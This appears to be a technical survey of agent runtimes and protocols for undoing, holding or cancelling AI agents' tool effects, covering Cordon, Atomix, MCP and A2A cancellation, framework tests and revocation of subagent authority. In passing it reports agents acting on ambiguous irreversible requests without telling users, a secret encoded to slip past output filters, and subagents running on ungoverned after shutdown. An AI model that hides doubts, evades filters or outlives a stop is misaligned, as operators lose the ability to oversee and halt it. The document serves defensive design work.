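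Another reason to leave irreversible steps until last is that early ones restrict the corrections available afterwards. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that the harm from such an action therefore includes everything that follows from it. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) prove that if an irreversible action conflicts with what the user turns out to want, no planner can then fully satisfy the user. This follows almost directly from the definition of "irreversible", but their advice to postpone these steps, or to build tools that come with their own reverse operation, is sound.

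Postponing isn't always possible. An agent that needs an answer from a supplier has to send the email before it can do the rest of the task. And if an early step has an undo deadline, it may become irreversible while the agent works on later ones.

### How often the agent would have to ask

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, or eight in every thousand. If each of those eight had an independent 2% chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one irreversible mistake per thousand calls would be about 15%. Pausing before each of the eight seems worthwhile to avoid that risk.

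Waghmare and Sufi's software would ask far more often, because it also stops for R2 and R3 actions and treats some calls as possible leaks. They applied it to recordings of 1,209 ordinary runs, mostly by customer-service agents. It would have asked for approval on 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or about 22%. A simpler rule that required approval for any call that writes something would have interrupted 1,895 times, so the five classes did not reduce interruptions in this test.

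Users may soon turn off a gate that requires approval for every fifth call. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they were still paying attention. But they could only interrupt after the agent had started, which can be too late for the eight calls that matter most.

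### Reversible actions can still do serious harm

An action that can be undone can still do harm. PocketOS got its data back, but only after customers had turned up for cars whose bookings were missing. Waghmare and Sufi accept this, and say their classes should not replace a separate judgement of how serious an action is.

The pause rule can include this harm with one more term:

p × (H + D) > c

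H is the damage done before anyone reverses the mistake. If an agent takes the shop's website offline for an hour on its busiest day, the operator can switch it back on, so D is zero. But if the shop loses €5,000 in sales during that hour, a 3% chance of error gives an expected loss of €150, which justifies a €10 check that a rule based on reversibility alone would skip.

H also depends on how quickly someone finds out that an action may need undoing, and agents can't be relied on to tell them. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling a flight reservation under a certain name, where the search reported two matching reservations but showed only one. They tested 13 models on a version in which the agent could reverse its action. Models that had previously held back acted more often in this version. Twelve models went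 ahead, and 11 of them told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs where they acted.

These were older models. Zhao and colleagues did not include the newest Claude and GPT models in the undo test, but in the original version those models always looked up the second record and never went ahead. Still, the suggested policy for R1 is "act, then notify", and the older models mostly acted without notifying. It would be safer for the program that carries out the tool calls to send the notice itself.

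## Holding effects until the whole task is checked: the Cordon runtime

Cordon, a research prototype from June 2026, is a runtime, the program that carries out a model's tool calls. It holds back the effects of those calls until the agent has worked through its task, then checks them together. A program that approves calls one at a time has to decide on each before it knows what the agent will do next.

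*Cordon* explains the idea with the example of an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads application logs, runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and drafts a message to the on-call team on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent needs to read the logs and tell the team, but the logs contain an API key, a secret string that gives access to a service. The key could pass from the logs into the summary and then into the message. If it does, deleting the message later won't help if someone has already copied the key.

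### From the first call to the commit

Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction with three phases. In the first phase, prepare, the agent works as usual while Cordon intercepts each call before it takes effect. Changes to local files go into shadow state, a separate view of the workspace for this task. The agent can read its note back from there, but the real folder doesn't change. The Slack message goes into the effect outbox, which stores the destination, the content, the state of any approval, an idempotency key and whether the message has been sent. A recovery log records commits, aborts, releases and anything that has passed out of Cordon's control.

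Cordon also records lineage, meaning which results were used to produce later ones. Here the chain runs from the log to the summary to the message. In the second phase, called validate, Cordon checks this chain along with the pending changes, the outbox and the agent's permissions. It then either commits, moving the file changes into the real workspace and releasing the message, or aborts, discarding both. If a person has to approve the message, the approval covers only that action and destination, for a limited time.

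The commit rule is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

A task T may commit only if it passes a check against Cₜ, which is the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time t. Its external effects E must also all still be waiting, and its local writes W and deletions D must still be reversible. Because the check uses the authority in force at that moment, if an operator withdraws the agent's permission to post on Slack halfway through the task, the message will fail even though the agent was allowed to post when it wrote it.

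For the online shop with the wrong customer list, Cordon would have given the operator more time to abort. If the agent and its subagent had still been working when the operator noticed the mistake, all the emails and refund requests would have been in the outbox, and one abort would have discarded them. But the check would probably have passed the February list, because the agent had permission to email customers and issue refunds, and nothing in the lineage would have looked suspicious. If the agent had finished before the operator noticed, Cordon would probably have released everything.

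### Why the whole task shows more than its calls

Any check examines only part of what an agent has done, and it cannot distinguish a harmful run from a harmless one if that part is identical in both. Suppose the agent encodes the API key as a string of letters and digits before posting it. A filter that searches outgoing text for known keys won't match the string, which could just as well be a build number. The string's lineage, however, shows that it came from a log containing a secret.

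This can also flag a harmless summary of the same log, because it has the same lineage. Cordon can pass such a message to a person, who then has to work out whether it contains the key. *Cordon* doesn't report how often these false alarms occur, which would determine whether people keep reading the requests or start approving them automatically.

Holding everything also delays messages that are useful only if they arrive early. An on-call team would want to hear about an outage immediately, even if the agent's note is still rough, so an operator would have to make the alert a separate task.

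### Recovering from a crash

A crash can interrupt any of these phases, and what Cordon does next depends on the last state it had recorded.

| State before the crash | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no record that anything ran | Aborts automatically |
| Executing, with partial records | Asks for manual review, because it can't tell how far a command got |
| Validating | Validates again |
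| About to commit | Finishes if the files still match the list of planned changes; otherwise rolls back |
| Committed, aborted or rolled back | Leaves the task alone, apart from unfinished outbox entries |

Messages still waiting in the outbox stay there, and cancelled ones stay cancelled. A message that Cordon had begun to send is harder to handle. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) tested whether the order of acting and saving progress could solve this. It built two versions of each test workflow, one for each order, and made each fail between the two steps. Acting first went wrong in 90 cases, because the record of a real effect could be lost and the agent could repeat it, while saving first went wrong in 93, because the record could show an effect that had never happened.

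Cordon therefore resends such a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it marks the message for audit or compensation. *Agent libOS* similarly blocks automatic repetition until a registered check has supplied enough evidence.

Every alternative to waiting relies on a guess about whether the payment went through. Repeating or reversing the payment carries the same risks as with the shop's timed-out refund. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, add that carrying on as if the payment went through may leave a bill unpaid, and that aborting without a refund may leave an unwanted payment standing. Waiting avoids all four errors but leaves the task unfinished, and an outside service may never confirm the outcome on its own. Waiting, as Cordon does, seems right for payments. For an outage alert, resending would be the better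 guess, because a duplicate does little harm and a missing message could do a lot.

### The test on 45 risky workflows

Cordon's developers built their own 45 test workflows, which combine nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. The risks include writing to sensitive files, leaking secrets and deleting large numbers of files. An agent without protection committed the harmful effect in all 45. Stand-ins for the existing defences, such as prompt checks, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only after the damage was done. Cordon stopped all 45 before the effects were committed.

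In one workflow, the agent reads a setup note and runs a helper command that looks routine but adds data to the settings for SSH, a program for logging in to other computers. A check on the request shows only the note and the helper command. Cordon runs the command in shadow state, finds the change to the SSH settings, and blocks it. In another workflow, a cleanup command stays inside the folder where the agent is allowed to work, so a sandbox lets it through. Cordon counts the files the command would delete and aborts because the number exceeds a set limit.

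The result shows that the mechanism works on the problems it was designed for, but the comparison favours Cordon. The developers chose risks that become visible only across several steps, and they used Cordon's own rules to define what counted as a violation. They also tested each stand-in on only the five workflows in its own category. The 14 is therefore the total for nine defences tested separately, and a company using several at once might have stopped more.

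Whether Cordon saved time depended on approvals. Excluding the wait for them, Cordon cut the average task time by 24.6–27.9% and the number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, by 23.6–28.4%. Much of the saving came from stopping harmful runs early, so it is weak evidence of savings on ordinary work. With the wait included, the average time rose from 25.55 seconds to 31.35 when every request was approved, and fell to 23.64 when risky ones were rejected. These figures imply a wait of only about 12 seconds per approval, and a person in a meeting would take far longer.

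Cordon did not visibly lower the success rate on ordinary tasks. Using DeepSeek-V4-Pro in both conditions, the success rate on a subset of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, was 87.5% without Cordon and 90% with it. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it was 100% in both conditions.

The developers tested rollback separately, using five scripted mistakes and no model. Cordon's median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could resume correctly afterwards in all 15 trials. Git's restore command took 10.99 milliseconds, left a median of 73 differences in the files, and passed none of the resume checks, because Git does not track every file that an agent creates. A more thorough Git cleanup passed 12 of 15 and failed where the agent had changed file permissions. The mistake, rollback and check together took a median of 179 milliseconds with Cordon, against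 100 to 111 with the Git methods, because Cordon does more of its bookkeeping before anything goes wrong.

All of this applies only to actions that pass through Cordon. If a plugin changes something in a way Cordon can't observe, Cordon can block the plugin or record that it ran, but it can't guarantee that the change will be undone.

### Atomix and earlier release

Cordon holds every external action, even those that would be easy to reverse. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that holds fewer. In its example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, and holds only the email. The agent receives real confirmations from the three companies and a notice that the email is queued. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix discards the email and cancels the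 other reservations, as a saga would.

Atomix also has to decide when the email may go, which is harder if several agents work on the same things. It numbers transactions in order and keeps a marker, called a frontier, for each resource, such as a customer's order. The frontier reaches e only when all transactions with lower numbers that touch the resource have finished. Transaction e may commit only when

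frontier(r) ≥ e, for every resource r that it has read or may change

Suppose transaction 7 cancels an order while transaction 8 changes its delivery address and prepares an email about the new address. Transaction 8 waits for 7. Because 7 has changed the order since 8 read it, Atomix aborts 8 and restarts it from the current state, so the customer never gets an email about delivering a cancelled order. Transactions on other orders don't have to wait.

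Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery by making tool calls fail at random in τ-bench's retail tasks, using GPT-4.1, now an old model. With a 30% chance of failure per call, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leftover or duplicate effects. Six other methods finished between 0 and 7%, but a seventh, which restores a checkpoint and repeats the calls, finished 16 of 30. In a larger comparison with a 10% failure rate and 114 runs per method, Atomix and the checkpoint method were again statistically tied, at 58.8% and 53.5%. These results are not a good reason to prefer Atomix to checkpoints for getting tasks finished.

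It is preferable because it holds back messages that should not go out. In a test with 500 such emails, Atomix released none, the checkpoint method released 200, and sagas, which rely on compensation, released 400. All the methods delivered the 500 legitimate emails. Two other methods also released none of the bad ones, but needed about 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

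Those 17 lines include a label showing whether the tool's effect can be reversed. When the email tool was mislabelled, Atomix released 300 of the 500. Developers can't count on tools to come with reliable labels. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools on Model Context Protocol servers and found that only 12.9% had a usable label for whether the tool was destructive.

Atomix also does not check whether a task makes sense. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid tasks. It stopped all 22 only when the researchers added a check designed to catch them.

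Both runtimes also release held actions one after another. If the shop's 400 emails passed the check and the system crashed during release, 250 might already have been sent while 150 remained in the outbox. *Beyond Memory* (2026) notes that no protocol on the sender's side can guarantee that an irreversible action and a change on an unrelated remote system either both happen or both fail. The receiving services would have to take part, as in two-phase commit.

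### When the task needs an answer

Holding a message works only if the agent can do the rest of its task without a reply. In Trofimov and Novikov's example, an agent negotiating for someone must send an offer before it can learn how the other side reacts. Cordon holds the offer until the task commits, but the agent can't complete the task without the other side's answer.

Programmers have met this problem in older systems. Oracle's *The Java EE 6 Tutorial* warns that a program will hang if it sends a message and waits for the reply within one transaction. An agent might fail less obviously, by repeatedly checking an empty inbox or by guessing the reply and carrying on.

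The same problem arises outside conversation. If the shop's agent has to look at the reissued invoices before emailing them, it can't hold back the cloud job that produces them. Atomix avoids part of this problem because it runs reversible calls immediately and returns their real results, but it holds emails as Cordon does.

A message that needs a reply can't be withheld, so compensation is the only remedy if it turns out to be wrong. The designer can still choose how many other effects must be released with it.

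### Splitting the task

*Split-Transactions for Open-Ended Activities* (Pu, Kaiser and Hutchinson, 1988) proposed a way to divide a running transaction in two, so that one part can commit now while the other continues. The intended use was engineering design, where a project can last for months and nobody can predict all its steps, but the method also suits an agent that has to stop and ask a question.

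In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed before the agent finds that the total is too high. It cancels the hotel but can't get a refund for the flight. If the prices had been known in advance, a runtime that held both bookings could have added them up and released neither. But if the hotel quoted its price only by email, the runtime would have to release the agent's email asking for the price before it could check the total.

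| Leaves in the first commit | Waits for the hotel's reply | Result if the room costs €700 |
|---|---|---|
| Flight booking and enquiry | Room booking | The traveller has paid €900 for a flight and can't afford the room |
| Enquiry only | Both bookings | The check finds a total of €1,600 and stops both |
| Enquiry and a temporary hold on a seat | Both bookings | The check stops both, and the hold expires |

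The second plan is much safer than the first, though the fare may rise while the agent waits. The third also removes that risk if the airline offers holds. In general, the first commit should contain the question and as little else as possible.

The agent's draft files can usually stay in shadow state while it waits. But Pu and colleagues require that A has not read anything B wrote, so if the enquiry quotes a figure from a draft budget, the draft has to commit along with the enquiry. Otherwise the agent could later roll back the draft, and the hotel would be working from a figure that no longer appears in the agent's records.

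Even with a good split, some effects can't be recalled. Aborting the second part doesn't recall the enquiry. The hotel may have kept a room free and turned another guest away, and withdrawing the enquiry won't bring that guest back. Trofimov and Novikov list such reactions among eight ways external effects can go wrong, and find that none of the six agent systems they compared, including Cordon and Atomix, controls them.

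Splitting also weakens the check, because the first commit happens before the later steps exist. In the outage example, the agent might ask an engineer a question, wait for the answer, and then post its summary. If the runtime began the second part with an empty lineage record, it could not trace the summary back to a log containing a key. The record therefore has to carry over from one commit to the next, along with the instructions for compensating effects already released.

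*Agentic Transaction* goes further and treats each round of exploring, acting and validating as a separate unit, releasing its effects only after validation. Shorter units let an agent get answers sooner. But an abort can discard only the effects the current unit is still holding, so the more often a task commits, the more its recall depends on compensation, as in a saga.

Negotiation is the hardest case because each round needs a commit and an offer can bind the sender once the other side accepts it. The check should therefore treat every offer as money already spent. With €900 set aside for the flight, the agent should not offer the hotel more than €600, even if it expects a refusal. An operator who steps in after three offers can discard a fourth that is still in the outbox, but can only ask the hotel to disregard the first three.

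## What happens after a cancel request: agent frameworks and protocols

An agent without an outbox acts as it goes, so an operator who spots a mistake has to cancel work already under way. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) lists interruptibility, the ability to stop an agent, among its seven practices. Many products now have a stop button, but the work can continue after the screen shows "cancelled".

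### One refund, cancelled too late

Suppose the online shop's operator presses stop while the refund tool is working on the 91st customer. The times are invented.

| Time | What happens | Operator's screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The refund tool starts and looks up the customer's order | Running |
| 1.0 s | The operator presses stop, which sends a **cancel request** | Stopping |
| 1.1 s | The agent's software sends back an **acknowledgement** | Cancelled |
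| 2.0 s | The tool sends the refund and the payment company accepts it, which is the **commit point** | Cancelled |
| 2.3 s | The customer receives €6, a **late effect** | Cancelled |
| 2.5 s | The payment company's confirmation arrives, and the agent's software discards it | Cancelled |

A late effect is one that happens after the operator is told that the run has stopped. It happens here because agent software often runs a slow tool on a separate worker thread so that the rest of the program doesn't freeze. Cancelling ends the program's wait for the tool, but the thread keeps running until the tool's code finishes.

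A remote service can produce the same result even when no thread is involved. If the payment company had accepted the refund at 0.9 seconds, the operator would have pressed stop after the commit point, and the money would still have arrived even though the screen showed "cancelled". The refund may also be complete while its confirmation is still on the way, which leaves the operator as unsure as with the refund that timed out.

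### An attempt, not a guarantee

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which many agents reach their tools, allows for all of these outcomes. Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), the client, which is the agent's side, names the request it wants to cancel. The server that runs the tool is then advised, but not required, to stop processing, free its resources and send no reply. It may ignore the message if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it. A timeout doesn't guarantee that the server stops either, because a client that has waited too long is advised to send the same kind of cancellation message and stop waiting.

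The client should also ignore any reply that arrives after it has cancelled. This keeps the software simple but makes recall harder, because the confirmation at 2.5 seconds is the best evidence that money moved. A framework could withhold the late reply from the model and still log it for the operator. But over HTTP, the client cancels by closing the stream that would have carried the reply, so there may be nothing to log. The operator then has to ask the payment company whether the payment went through.

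The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an extension for long jobs in which the server returns a task identifier and the client periodically checks the task's status. MCP's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge a cancel request, but "a server is not obligated to actually stop the work". After the acknowledgement, the task may still show as working and may end as completed.

In an earlier version, the server answered a cancel request with the task's current status. Chang and McCaffrey (2026) explain in *Tasks Extension* that they dropped this because a separate worker often decides later whether and when to stop, so the status would usually just repeat what the next check shows. The change is reasonable, but the acknowledgement now contains no information about the work. The extension also lets the client delete its records of the task as soon as it sends the cancel request. An operator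 who may have to repair something should keep those records and continue checking the task's status.

A final status of "cancelled" means only that the task ended before completion. The shop's invoice job can have this status even if it replaced 200 of its 400 invoice files before it stopped.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025, is a protocol for handing tasks from one agent to another. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows attempts to cancel a task, but "success is not guaranteed" because the task may already have finished or failed, or may have reached a stage where the server doesn't support cancellation. A2A returns the task's updated status, and it returns an explicit error if the task has already ended. That error shows the operator that cancelling is no longer an option and repair may be needed.

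Individual services may offer less. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for one version of the A2A cancel call, says that the caller should expect no more updates about the task, "if supported". However, a task can still have effects after its updates stop.

In the Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to code editors, the side doing the work must still answer a cancelled request, either with data such as partial results or with an error code that marks the request as cancelled. The caller can wait for that answer before reporting anything to the user.

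### Why remote work makes a stronger promise hard

A stronger rule would be that nothing more happens once the server has acknowledged the cancel request. The server would then have to wait to acknowledge the request until it had confirmed that every worker had stopped. If a worker lost its connection, the server couldn't determine whether the worker had crashed or was about to send a payment, and the operator might wait indefinitely. An immediate acknowledgement avoids this wait but doesn't confirm that the workers have stopped.

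The cancel request also takes time to arrive, and the tool may finish in the meantime. Model Context Protocol requires both sides to handle such races, which no specification can prevent. The tool may also depend on services that can't cancel anything, or on other agents. A2A treats the remote agent as opaque (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The caller sees the status of its task but not the tools behind it, so it can't check for itself what is still running. In the agent framework Agno, the A2A cancel call doesn't work on remote agents, according to Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*.

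Whether a tool can stop early depends on whoever wrote it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) library for Ruby, for example, doesn't forcibly end a tool's code, according to its *Cancellation* guide. Long-running tools have to check a cancellation token, which shows whether the client has cancelled, and exit if it has. A tool that issues a list of refunds could check before each one. A cancel request that arrived just after a check would be too late to stop that refund but could still stop the rest.

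### Six frameworks, tested without a model

Agent frameworks are software libraries for building agents, and they usually provide the code that runs when a user presses stop. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether six open-source frameworks prevent a run from having any further effect after the caller sees that it has been cancelled or has timed out.

Each test was a very small workflow with no language model, in which an ordinary function stood in for the tool and wrote a line to a log at its commit point. Khan cancelled the run or let a deadline pass. Khan had decided before running the tests that a framework would fail if the log line appeared after the caller had seen the stop. Leaving out the model makes sense because stopping a run is the framework's job, and a model would only add random variation. The results were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

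| Framework | Cancel, tool on a worker thread | Cancel, asynchronous tool | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Late effect | Met the condition | Late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late effect | No result | Met the condition |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late effect | Met the condition | Late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late effect | Met the condition | Met the condition for asynchronous tools; refuses a timeout on others |
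| CrewAI | Late effect | No result | Reported only after the effect had happened |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Not applicable | Late effect | Late effect |

In at least one test of every framework, a tool took effect after cancellation. All five Python frameworks failed when the tool ran on a worker thread, and the three that Khan tested with asynchronous tools passed. Asynchronous code returns control to the main program whenever it waits, and in Python the program can end it at that point. LangGraph.js failed even with asynchronous code because JavaScript has no way to interrupt it. A developer who changes an asynchronous Python tool to run on a worker thread may therefore break cancellation without noticing, since the tool otherwise works as before.

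The timeout results are harder to compare. LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program, a common workaround. CrewAI technically had no late effect, because it reported the timeout only after the tool had finished, but the effect still happened and the caller waited past the deadline. LlamaIndex passed, but it may not do so with every kind of tool, because Khan also found a public bug report about a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout.

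The OpenAI Agents SDK has the most sensible approach to timeouts. It raises an error if a developer sets a time limit on a synchronous tool, meaning one that keeps its thread until it finishes. The developer therefore learns that the limit won't work while building the agent rather than during an incident. The tool still has no deadline, though, and cancelling a run while such a tool was on a worker thread did not stop the tool from taking effect later.

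Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system for workflows that have to survive crashes. A tool that regularly reported back to Temporal received the cancellation and stopped. When a tool never reported back, its action still took effect after the caller had seen the run as cancelled, which matches Temporal's documentation. Developers who move an agent to such a system therefore still need to write tools that can stop.

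Some actions could also take effect while a run was paused for a person's approval. Khan considers this more serious than late effects after a cancellation, which involve only the one effect in progress. That reasoning holds only if each tool call has a single effect. If the shop's refund tool loops through the whole list, a single call that survives the cancellation could send all 310 remaining refunds.

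The tests show that late effects can happen but don't measure how often. Khan searched the six frameworks' public issue trackers and found only two direct reports of failed cancellation, one for LangGraph and one for LlamaIndex. The number of reports is probably a poor measure of how often cancellation fails, because someone who has seen "cancelled" has little reason to look for a later effect.

### A gate that refuses cancelled runs

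Khan's proposed repair, SoundGate, is a small program that runs separately from the agent and leaves the frameworks unchanged. Before a tool does anything with an outside effect, a wrapper around the tool sends the gate an identifier for the run and a key for the action. The tool acts only if the gate returns "release". When the operator cancels a run, the gate records the cancellation, drops any of the run's effects that are waiting for approval, and rejects everything the run submits afterwards. A check like this, at the place where effects happen, is called a fence.

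With the gate in place, the shop's worker thread would still look up the 91st order after the operator pressed stop. At 2.0 seconds the gate would deny the tool's release request, and the tool would send nothing. The gate doesn't need to interrupt the thread, so the tool's programming style and language don't matter. In Khan's tests the gate blocked the late effects in all six frameworks and still let legitimate actions through. It added about 1 millisecond per write, which is negligible for an agent whose model takes seconds to choose each action.

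The gate works only if every effect passes through it. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, that tool can still act after a cancellation, and the gate has no record of it. Khan supplies a program that searches the code for unwrapped calls, but it misses some kinds of call. A stricter option is to have the operating system block all of the tools' network connections except those to the gate. An unwrapped tool then fails with an error on first use, which is much easier to notice. Changes to local files need separate restrictions.

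The gate also can't recall an action it has already released. If it released the 91st refund at 0.9 seconds and the operator pressed stop at 1.0, the request could still reach the payment company at 1.2, after the acknowledgement. A cancelled run therefore reaches quiescence only when everything released before the cancellation has gone through or failed. The gate doesn't stop computation either, so a cloud job can keep running and adding to the bill even when the gate blocks its effects.

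Cancellations also have to survive a crash of the gate. The basic version keeps them only in memory, so after a restart it could release an effect from a run that the operator had cancelled. An optional log on disk prevents this. When Khan abruptly killed the gate in a test of the log, it still refused the cancelled run after restarting. Although the program is small, Khan's checks exposed two errors during development, one of which could have released the same effect twice.

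Khan acknowledges that a framework could include its own gate, but a company can use a separate gate with several frameworks and keep it when they change. Checking for cancellation inside each tool may be enough for a company with one framework and a handful of tools. If a company has dozens of tools from different suppliers, the gate looks like the better choice, provided the company also blocks ways to bypass it.

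### What the operator should see

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out 30 design decisions for the harness, the program around a model that carries out its tool calls and shows a person what happened. Each decision comes with conditions to test. The core condition for stopping is that no new tool call or model request starts after a stop.

Joshi's core rule is weaker than Khan's condition. A refund call that is already running when the operator presses stop can finish without breaking the rule, even if it has 310 refunds left to send. Joshi's desktop harness, Crewroom, passed a test of the core rule but failed the checklist item on stopping as a whole. Two further conditions for stopping are still either unresolved or known to be false for Crewroom. Joshi was the only rater, but builders have little reason to invent failures in their own product.

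Two of Joshi's other conditions concern the record kept after a stop. The harness should store exactly one reason for the end of each turn, such as a stop or a spending limit. Every tool call that a person saw start should later appear as finished, failed or not run. Crewroom met the condition on tool calls but failed the checklist item on how turns end.

The shop needs more than a one-word status. At 1.1 seconds, the screen could show "stop requested, one refund in progress". With a gate, it could add "no new refunds will be released" as soon as the gate had recorded the cancellation. Without a gate, the 91st refund would go through, and the final message should wait for the confirmation at 2.5 seconds. That message would read "90 refunds confirmed, 1 unknown, 309 not sent". The unknown refund is the one that timed out earlier.

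## Recalling subagents and the work they have passed on

When an agent hands work to a subagent or another company's service, the operator's stop button and a gate around the agent's own tools may not reach that work. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent that has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a real effect.

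For the online shop, the reservation might be €60 that the payment company has set aside for ten refunds, with a queued instruction to pay them at six o'clock. Even if the operator took all three steps at five, the ten customers would still receive the money at six.

### What can outlive the agent that started it

Zhu and Wang use the word "carrier" for anything that can keep an agent's authority alive, pass it on or use it.

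| Carrier | What it can do after the parent stops | Where someone has to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent or child process | Keep making tool calls | At the services it calls |
| Credential derived from the parent's | Keep working until it expires or someone revokes it | At its issuer, and at any service that has stored an earlier approval |
| Queue entry or saved retry | Wait for a worker to carry it out | At the worker, or where the effect happens |
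| Timer or scheduled job | Start new tasks, possibly for months | At the scheduler |
| Webhook (a call that an outside event triggers) | Start a task when the event occurs | At the service that receives the call |
| Reservation or prepared payment | Go through without another check of the credential | At the provider that holds it |

Stopping the parent doesn't by itself stop any of these, because each exists in another program that usually doesn't check whether the parent is still running. A cancel request may not stop them either, since neither MCP nor A2A guarantees that the underlying work will stop.

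*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes a case in which someone terminates a supervisor but its subagents "continue running invisibly and ungoverned". It recommends that a supervisor pass a shutdown signal down to its subagents. It also recommends a time limit on each agent's life and caps on the number of subagents and the resources they can consume. These limits are necessary because the signal won't get through if the supervisor has crashed or a subagent has lost its connection.

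Ordinary child processes can also keep running after a stop. In Crewroom, Joshi's desktop harness, stopping a chat also stopped its helper agents. But in all three trials of pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command in one-shot mode, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion" while the command kept running and completed its side effect.

Stopping an agent can start new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) considers an agent that sends a regular signal, and another task that runs if the signal stops. The operator has to disable that task before stopping the agent. If the agent provides a service that has to continue, a trusted replacement must take over first. *Safe AI Evaluation* proposes keeping a record of everything each agent starts, delegates or schedules, and the permissions it uses, so that a shutdown program can look up what to cancel. If the records are incomplete,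 the program may also have to interrupt unrelated tasks.

### Retiring an authority and accounting for its work

A list of carriers shows what to stop, but the operator also needs to know when nothing more can happen. Zhu and Wang's protocol establishes this for one "root", an original grant of authority such as the operator's permission to refund everyone on the list. They call the result root-scoped quiescence. Each root has a numbered epoch, and all work under it carries the epoch number that was current when the work received its authority.

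To withdraw the permission, a central ledger retires epoch 1 and starts epoch 2 in one step that survives a crash. After that, nobody can issue, extend or delegate authority under epoch 1, and epoch 2 contains no permission until somebody grants one. The same step finalizes the lists of services to check and messages already sent between them.

Retiring the epoch doesn't block effects that the agent has already set in motion, because the payment company may not have heard about the retirement yet. Every service where effects happen must therefore put up a fence that rejects work from epoch 1. Suppose the ledger retires the epoch at 5:00:00, and the payment company accepts refund 91 at 5:00:03 and puts up its fence at 5:00:05. The fence rejects refund 92, which arrives at 5:00:06. Refund 91 stands, even though the operator had already withdrawn the authority, and the payment company must issue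 a receipt showing that it accepted the refund before it put up the fence. Only the order of events at the payment company matters, so its clock doesn't have to agree with the ledger's.

The protocol then accounts for each carrier. A carrier is accounted for if it has ended or can no longer cause an effect, if it committed its effect before the fence and has a receipt, or if it continues under a different authority that is still valid. Any other carrier counts as open or unknown.

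A recall can still miss work that is in transit between services. If a scheduling service has just sent the ten refunds to the payment company and the message hasn't arrived, both can correctly report that they have no refunds waiting.

To catch them, the protocol gives every message between services a unique identifier and matches each record of sending with exactly one final receipt. The receipt must show that the receiver accepted the message, that a fence rejected it, or that it expired under a deadline the receiver enforces. If the receiver accepted the message, the receipt also names the task it became, and that task must be accounted for too. Comparing totals would not be enough, because if a service sends messages 1 and 2 and the receiver gets message 1 twice, both sides count two messages while message 2 is still missing.

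This part of the protocol comes from research on termination detection, the problem of determining when a computation spread over many machines has finished. Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a method in 1980, and Friedemann Mattern published methods based on counting messages in 1987. These methods check that every process is idle and that no message is in transit. That test is too strict for recalling an agent because a worker may be busy with somebody else's legitimate task, which is no reason to keep waiting. It is also too lenient because every process may be idle while a timer is set to pay refunds later.

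### Why a timeout never counts as success

The protocol returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that every listed service has put up its fence and that the evidence accounts for every carrier and message. "Not quiescent" means that the evidence shows something specific is still open, such as a queued refund. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory but nothing is known to be open. If one service reports a queued refund and another doesn't reply at all, the verdict is "not quiescent", because the refund is known to be open regardless of the missing reply.

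If the payment company hasn't replied after an hour, it may have lost the ten refunds in a crash, or it may be holding them until six. Zhu and Wang prove that if a service can neither list its pending work nor block it, no outside observer can always give the right verdict. The verdict after a timeout therefore stays "indeterminate". If a message has expired, however, a receiver that enforces the deadline will refuse it.

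The drawback is that one uncooperative supplier can prevent a "quiescent" verdict forever. The operator can still limit the damage, for instance by emptying the account that pays the refunds. A program that may never reach the verdict seems better than one that reports success after enough silence.

### When two users share a subagent

The obvious way to deal with subagents is to revoke every agent below the one that went wrong. This works if each agent has a single parent, as in the agent tree of *L3M* (2026), a runtime in which retiring an agent retires everything beneath it. Revoking this way causes problems when agents share a specialist.

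Suppose the shop authorises agent A to handle refunds and agent B to pay suppliers for the finance team. Both delegate payments to subagent C, which uses subagent D to email receipts:

shop → A → C → D
shop → B → C → D

If the operator withdraws A's delegation to C and the system revokes everything from C downwards, the suppliers don't get paid, although finance's permission is still valid.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a more precise rule. Let G be the graph of delegations, and let reach(G) be the set of agents that a valid chain of delegations connects to a trusted starting point, here the shop. If someone withdraws delegation e, the agents to revoke are

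reach(G) − reach(G without e)

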